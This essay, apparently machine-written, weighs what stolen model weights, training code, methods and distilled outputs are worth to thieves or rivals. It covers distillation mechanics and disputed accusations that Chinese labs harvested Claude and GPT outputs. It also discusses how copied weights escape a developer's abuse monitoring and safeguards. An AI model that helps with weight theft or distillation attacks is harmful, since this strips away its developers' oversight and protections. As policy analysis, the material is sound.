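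A national cluster could produce close to 10^13 tokens a day, which is roughly what Chan and colleagues estimate OpenAI can generate. A government could offer the model to its ministries, companies and armed forces without making a profit. But copying Large 4 would save the government hardly any computing, because the cluster could repeat the pre-training in 13 hours. A government with this much hardware gains most from copying a model that its own engineers don't know how to make.

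### What a copy is worth

In a 2024 report, the research institute RAND argued for protecting a model's weights because they combine the results of expensive computing, data and research, and anyone who obtains them can use the model for a small fraction of its development cost. That makes weights an attractive target, but a copy isn't necessarily worth what the developer spent.

In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a post he describes as hastily written, Banerjee doubts that thieves could make much money. A country such as Russia lacks the hardware to compete with OpenAI on price, and OpenAI could respond to a rival service by releasing its best model. A public service would also risk exposing the theft, because a developer can train its model to react to a secret phrase and then try that phrase on the service. Another government might pay more than $100 million for the weights, but Banerjee isn't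 sure they would be worth that much. The seller also couldn't stop the first buyer from passing the file on.

He expects a thief to learn little about how to build the next model. Weights reveal the architecture, but not the data or the failed experiments behind it. A model trained on its developer's internal documents could be an exception, since it might repeat their contents.

These doubts are most convincing when the thief wants to sell something. A government that cannot buy access to a foreign model, or doesn't want to send secret documents to a foreign company, may value a copy far above the market price of the tokens it generates.

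Open-weight models limit even that value, because a buyer can wait for one that is equally good. DeepSeek's open-weight R1 came close to OpenAI's o1 four months after OpenAI released a preview of o1. With the same lag, someone who obtained a closed model two months after its release would be only two months ahead of everyone who waited for a free equivalent. Banerjee makes the same argument, assuming a lag of a couple of months.

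The lag varies by task, however. In a blind comparison reported by Mistral, graders preferred Large 4's code to that of three other open-weight models, but they preferred the code of Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 5.5 to Large 4's on 78% of the prompts. In computer security, Large 4 can be more useful than the closed models to people whose requests those models refuse. According to ITPro, Mistral said that Large 4 solved 93% of the exercises in Cybench, a set of security problems, while Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored near zero because they refused parts of the work. Those low scores don't show what the closed models could do for someone who held their weights.

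The holder of a copy also loses their advantage over other people as software progress makes an equally capable model cheaper to train. But the copy will still do the same tasks in ten years, so a holder who only needs those tasks loses nothing when a better model appears.

Banerjee sees more value in a model that its developer uses internally and hasn't released. He imagines one that makes AI research five times as fast. A country that was behind could steal it, get the same speedup and, he argues, overtake the leader much more easily.

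A stolen model alone would help the thief keep up with the leader, but not overtake it. Suppose the thief is a year behind and the model lets it work at five times its normal pace. It reaches the leader's current position in 2.4 months, but the leader uses the same model and makes another year's worth of normal progress in that time. The theft shortens the delay from twelve months to 2.4 and stops the leader from pulling away, which is valuable. Overtaking the leader would require more computing power, better researchers or a pause by the leader. The thief would also need chips for experiments. In Dean's forecast for late 2027, the leading company uses 6% of its computing power to run AI researchers and 35% on their experiments.

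The cost of running a model can reduce the value of its weights further. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, considers a future in which training stops growing and developers improve their models by using 100 times as much compute for each answer. The same chips could then run only 5,800 copies, instead of the 580,000 in the earlier calculation. A thief avoids the cost of training but still has to pay to run the model. If the two costs were originally equal, free weights would save half the total at first, but only about 1% once the model cost 100 times as much to run.

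At Mistral's price, a copy that writes 10 tokens a second costs less than 8 cents an hour. If the same work took 100 times as many tokens, an hour's worth would cost about $7.60, and hiring a person would be cheaper in much of the world. Needing more tokens would also make open-weight models less attractive, as Ord points out, because their users pay the same running costs.

Ord makes an exception for someone who needs only a few good answers, such as information that would help with a chemical or biological weapon. That person doesn't have to serve millions of users, and letting models reason for longer makes more of them good enough for the task. The single server in the example produces about 690 million tokens a day, enough for nearly 700 attempts of a million tokens each.

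The developer's safeguards also matter most here, but they may not constrain someone who has the weights. A company that runs its own model can watch for abuse and close accounts, but it can't do this for a copy on somebody else's machine. Mistral reports that Large 4 refuses 96.6% of malicious requests about cyberattacks, but this figure describes the published model and may not hold for versions that users modify. According to news.at, the company acknowledges that the model could make real attacks easier. It cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

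## What copied code, methods or outputs let their holder build

Somebody who copies a model's weights can skip its training. Training code, methods and outputs only help to produce a model, so their holder needs hardware to train it as well as to run it. Teaching an existing model to imitate another one's answers can take a few days on a single server, while repeating a leading training run takes as much computing as the original.

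### Training code

Training code specifies the architecture, the learning algorithm, the settings and how to divide the work among chips. A copy can save months of engineering, but it doesn't shorten the final run. Training DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours, so someone with a perfect copy of its code and eight similar chips would need 40 years to repeat the run.

The holder saves more compute by skipping experiments. If only a tenth of a company's research compute goes to final training runs, as one estimate for OpenAI in 2024 implies, a complete recipe could in principle make much of the rest unnecessary. But developers who learn from others still experiment a great deal. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese companies with much less compute than the leaders, use far more of it for experiments than for final runs.

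Someone who copies training code without the data lacks a large part of what makes training efficient. In Patel and Han's small training runs, better text saved more compute than better training recipes did.

Nathan Lambert, who helped build the fully open language model Olmo 3, writes in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that the team used millions of chip-hours just to generate artificial training text. One million chip-hours would occupy a thousand chips for six weeks, or eight chips for 14 years. The team published its data, so anyone repeating the training can skip this step, but someone who had copied only the code would have to generate the text again.

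Code also records the settings that worked, but usually not why they worked. When a run goes wrong on different chips or at a different size, someone has to know which setting to change.

### Methods

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), examines the methods that AI companies might want to keep secret. It defines an algorithmic insight as a new technique or piece of design know-how that materially improves AI systems. The definition includes code that implements the technique, but excludes weights and raw data.

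Insights vary greatly in size. Some take a few sentences to explain, while a complete training system may run to tens of thousands of lines of code. A small insight isn't necessarily a minor one, since the attention mechanism behind the transformer is both compact and enormously valuable. Most of the examples in the report's appendix are now public, and several are easy to summarise:

| Method | The idea | Hardware needed to use it |
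|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla's rule | increase parameters and training tokens at the same rate | a large training cluster, to gain much |
| Learning from human feedback | train a model towards answers that people prefer | enough chips to adjust an existing model |
| Low-rank adaptation | freeze the weights and train a small set of additional ones | one server, even for some very large models |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | have the model write out its reasoning before it answers | whatever runs the model |

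A company can keep weights on a few secured servers, but its researchers and engineers need to know its methods to do their jobs. The same insight may exist in code, internal documents and several people's memories. Dividing staff into groups that each know only part of the methods reduces how much any one person could leak. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the highest levels of protection to involve restrictions on travel, communication and remote work that would slow research. Their conclusions draw on a workshop and interviews with 20 experts, and they didn't try to measure the value of any particular insight.

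One view is that model weights are useful immediately, while insights are useful for longer. Someone who had learned how to train on human feedback before the techniques were published would not have had a model to use, but could have improved every language model they trained afterwards. This advantage depends on having compute, data and skilled engineers. Methods for adapting or running existing models need the least hardware and could help a small team get more out of an open-weight model.

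The benefit of a copied pre-training method depends heavily on the size of the holder's machine. Suppose a method has a compute-equivalent gain of 3×, and its holder can afford a run of 10^25 FLOP. The run now produces a model that would have taken 3 × 10^25 FLOP with the old method. Renting enough H100s to get the same improvement would cost about $28 million, at $2 per chip-hour and 40% utilisation. For a holder who can afford only 10^22 FLOP, the method replaces about $28,000 of rented computing. If the gain grows with scale, as it does for Chinchilla's rule, the small holder benefits even less.

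A copied method can narrow the gap between two companies. Suppose the leader has ten times as much compute as its rival and a secret method that makes that compute three times as effective. The leader then has 30 times as much effective compute, but only ten times as much if the rival copies the method. Epoch AI doubts that copying can narrow the gap much further. The leader can also learn from its rival, especially if the rival publishes its work. And the rival might need three months for a new training run, during which the leader keeps improving.

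Outsiders sometimes need only the outline of a method to build a working imitation. In 2021, a small academic team released RoseTTAFold, an attempt to reproduce AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. The team knew the general design, but not the exact architecture or training details. Within seven months of AlphaFold 2's release, RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on a standard measure, against AlphaFold 2's 90%. Epoch AI estimates that its training took 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP, about half as much as AlphaFold 2's. A machine running at one petaflop/s could do that much computation in 16 days. The team could imitate AlphaFold 2 on modest hardware because the original hadn't needed much compute either.

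Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that a secret insight stays useful for weeks to years. An insight that gives a 3× improvement puts its holder a year ahead if software improves threefold a year, but less than six months ahead if it improves tenfold a year. The lead ends sooner if someone else makes the same discovery.

### How distillation works

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers often use it to make small models cheaply. *Distillation Scaling Laws* explains that training a capable small model without distillation can take many trillions of tokens.

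In the original form of distillation, the student learns the teacher's probabilities for every possible answer. Given "I think this is the beginning of a beautiful …", the language model BERT assigns high probabilities to "day" and "life", and lower ones to words such as "future" and "story". The student's training minimises

loss = −Σ tᵢ log(sᵢ)

where tᵢ is the probability the teacher gives to word i, and sᵢ is the student's. Ordinary training sets t to 1 for the word that actually appears in the text and 0 for every other word. The teacher's probabilities carry more information, because they also show which of the other words would have been reasonable.

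Companies that sell access to their models don't usually reveal all these probabilities, so most distillation from a competitor's model uses only its text:

1. The developer chooses prompts in areas where the student needs to improve, such as programming.
2. The teacher answers them.
3. The developer discards bad answers, for instance by running the code to see whether it works.
4. The student, which has usually been through pre-training already, learns to predict the remaining answers token by token.

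*DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT* (Sanh, Debut and colleagues, 2019) is an early example of training a student model on BERT's full output probabilities. The student had half as many layers as BERT, which cut the number of parameters from 110 million to 66 million. It scored 77.0 on a collection of language tests, 97% of BERT's 79.5. The loss was uneven, and on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the score fell from 69.3 to 59.9.

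Sanh and colleagues trained DistilBERT on eight V100 chips for about 90 hours, or 720 chip-hours. They compared this with RoBERTa, a more heavily trained successor to BERT, which took 1,024 V100s for a day, so DistilBERT used about 3% as much compute. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT as needing only 3% of the compute used to train BERT, but that figure seems to come from the comparison with RoBERTa. The paper doesn't report BERT's own training compute, and the saving compared with BERT was probably smaller.

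DistilBERT's training also used more than BERT's outputs. The researchers first copied the weights from every other layer of BERT into DistilBERT, then trained its internal values to resemble BERT's. Starting from random weights instead lowered the score by 3.7 points, to about 92% of BERT's. Someone with only a model's text has less to learn from than either version of DistilBERT had.

### What a student can learn

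A more recent example used DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 as the teacher and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models as students. Epoch AI compares the results on AIME and MATH, two sets of mathematics problems, and on the science questions in GPQA Diamond:

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
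| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

R1 has 671 billion parameters in total, so the largest student is closer to it in active parameters than in total size. The smaller students kept most of their teacher's ability on MATH but much less of it on the harder tests.

The training set contained about 800,000 examples of 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion tokens. One pass through it with the 32-billion-parameter student takes

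6 × (32 × 10^9) × (4 × 10^9) ≈ 7.7 × 10^20 FLOP.

A server with eight H100s could finish that in about three days at 40% utilisation. But the student was already pre-trained. Even at Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter, pre-training a model of that size would take 160 times as much compute, so the small compute budget is enough only for someone who can start from an open-weight model.

Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can make compute several times more effective across a broad range of abilities, and much more effective on a narrow set of tasks. It warns that developers may tune distilled models for particular benchmarks, which would make the gains look larger than they are.

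Distillation also makes software progress harder to measure. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^25 FLOP, and a year later a student model trained on its answers reaches the same scores with 2 × 10^24. If we count only the student's compute, software seems to have become five times as efficient in a year. But the student couldn't have existed without the first model, and together they took 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, plus the compute needed to generate the answers. A company that gets the answers from another company does need only a fifth of the compute, because the other company paid to train the first model. That doesn't mean anyone could have reached those scores for the first time with a fifth of the compute.

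Imitation alone does not take a student model past the frontier, because the student's training loss is lowest when its predictions match the teacher's, mistakes included. Students do sometimes overtake their teachers, since a developer can select the teacher's best answers, add other data and train the student further. Lambert recalls that Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was ahead of its larger Opus model for a time, and attributes much of this to good distillation from versions of Opus. To pass the best model in the world this way, a developer has to do something that the teacher's owner hasn't already done.

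### Disputed claims about Chinese laboratories

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, accused three Chinese developers of training on the outputs of its Claude models, in breach of its terms. Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 accounts. According to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), Anthropic's September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), named seven laboratories and attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone.

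Lambert assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. Applying this to all four companies gives a rough idea of scale:

| Developer | Exchanges, according to Anthropic | Implied tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | 1.5–4 billion |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | 34–85 billion |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | 130–325 billion |
| Alibaba | over 151 million | 1.5–3.8 trillion |

The Alibaba figure would be a tenth to a quarter of the text used to pre-train DeepSeek-V3, but the Alibaba exchanges may have been much shorter than Lambert assumed the others were.

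OpenAI has made similar accusations. According to Just Security, it told a US House committee in February that DeepSeek employees had systematically collected its models' outputs. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reported a further allegation against Moonshot in September. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* adds that OpenAI identified related activity across more than 15,000 users and attributed a core group of them to people linked to Moonshot. Moonshot has previously denied developing its models through distillation. Later claims that Moonshot and DeepSeek relied heavily on GPT-6 Astra come from anonymous sources. All the figures come from the companies making the accusations, and no independent party has published the records behind them.

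Even if the counts are right, they don't measure how much the students gained. Anthropic claims the Chinese laboratories' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on American models. Lambert disagrees. He considers the DeepSeek total negligible for a model of its size, but thinks the Moonshot and MiniMax amounts could meaningfully improve the later stages of training. For comparison, the equivalent dataset for Olmo 3 had 20 billion tokens.

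Lambert mainly argues that the best models now depend on large-scale reinforcement learning. A model has to practise on its own attempts, so another model's answers can't replace them, and generating those attempts takes most of the compute at this stage. In a later post, *How distillation is used today*, he says distillation is most useful for getting a model started in a new domain, and he expects its share of the improvement to keep falling. He adds that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, and that training on another model's answers can make a student worse.

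In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), Millidge says he thinks outputs from leading models give a student model an efficient start in reasoning, but that losing access to them wouldn't hold Chinese developers back very much. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, which describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, notes that distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced computing.

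Both sides have an interest in the answer. Anthropic sells the models in question and supports export controls on chips, while Lambert uses distillation to build open models. Epoch AI takes a middle position. It guesses that distillation reduces a tenfold compute disadvantage severalfold but doesn't eliminate it.

Better evidence may come from Anthropic's new safeguards, which the company believes have cut data collection by 90% to 99%. If Millidge is right, the affected laboratories should keep improving at nearly the same pace. But if they have switched to OpenAI's models, as IBTimes UK's sources claim, their progress won't show whether Millidge is right.

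### The four kinds of copy compared

Copied outputs can go out of date very quickly. When Anthropic released a new model while MiniMax was collecting data, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its requests to the new model within 24 hours. The older outputs can still be used to train the same skills, but they no longer come from the best available model. Copied training code goes out of date when better methods replace the ones it contains.

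| Copy | What it enables at once | What it enables with a large cluster | How quickly it loses value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | running the model and adapting it lightly | serving millions of users and retraining every weight | the abilities remain, but the lead ends when others have an equally good model, sometimes within months |
| Training code | training small models and studying the procedure | repeating the original training, given similar data and skilled staff | over a year or so, as methods improve |
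| Methods | better use of existing models, in some cases | more capable models, over several generations | in weeks to years, depending on when others discover or publish them |
| Outputs | teaching selected skills to an existing model | broader improvement, followed by the student's own reinforcement learning | often within months, as better teachers appear |
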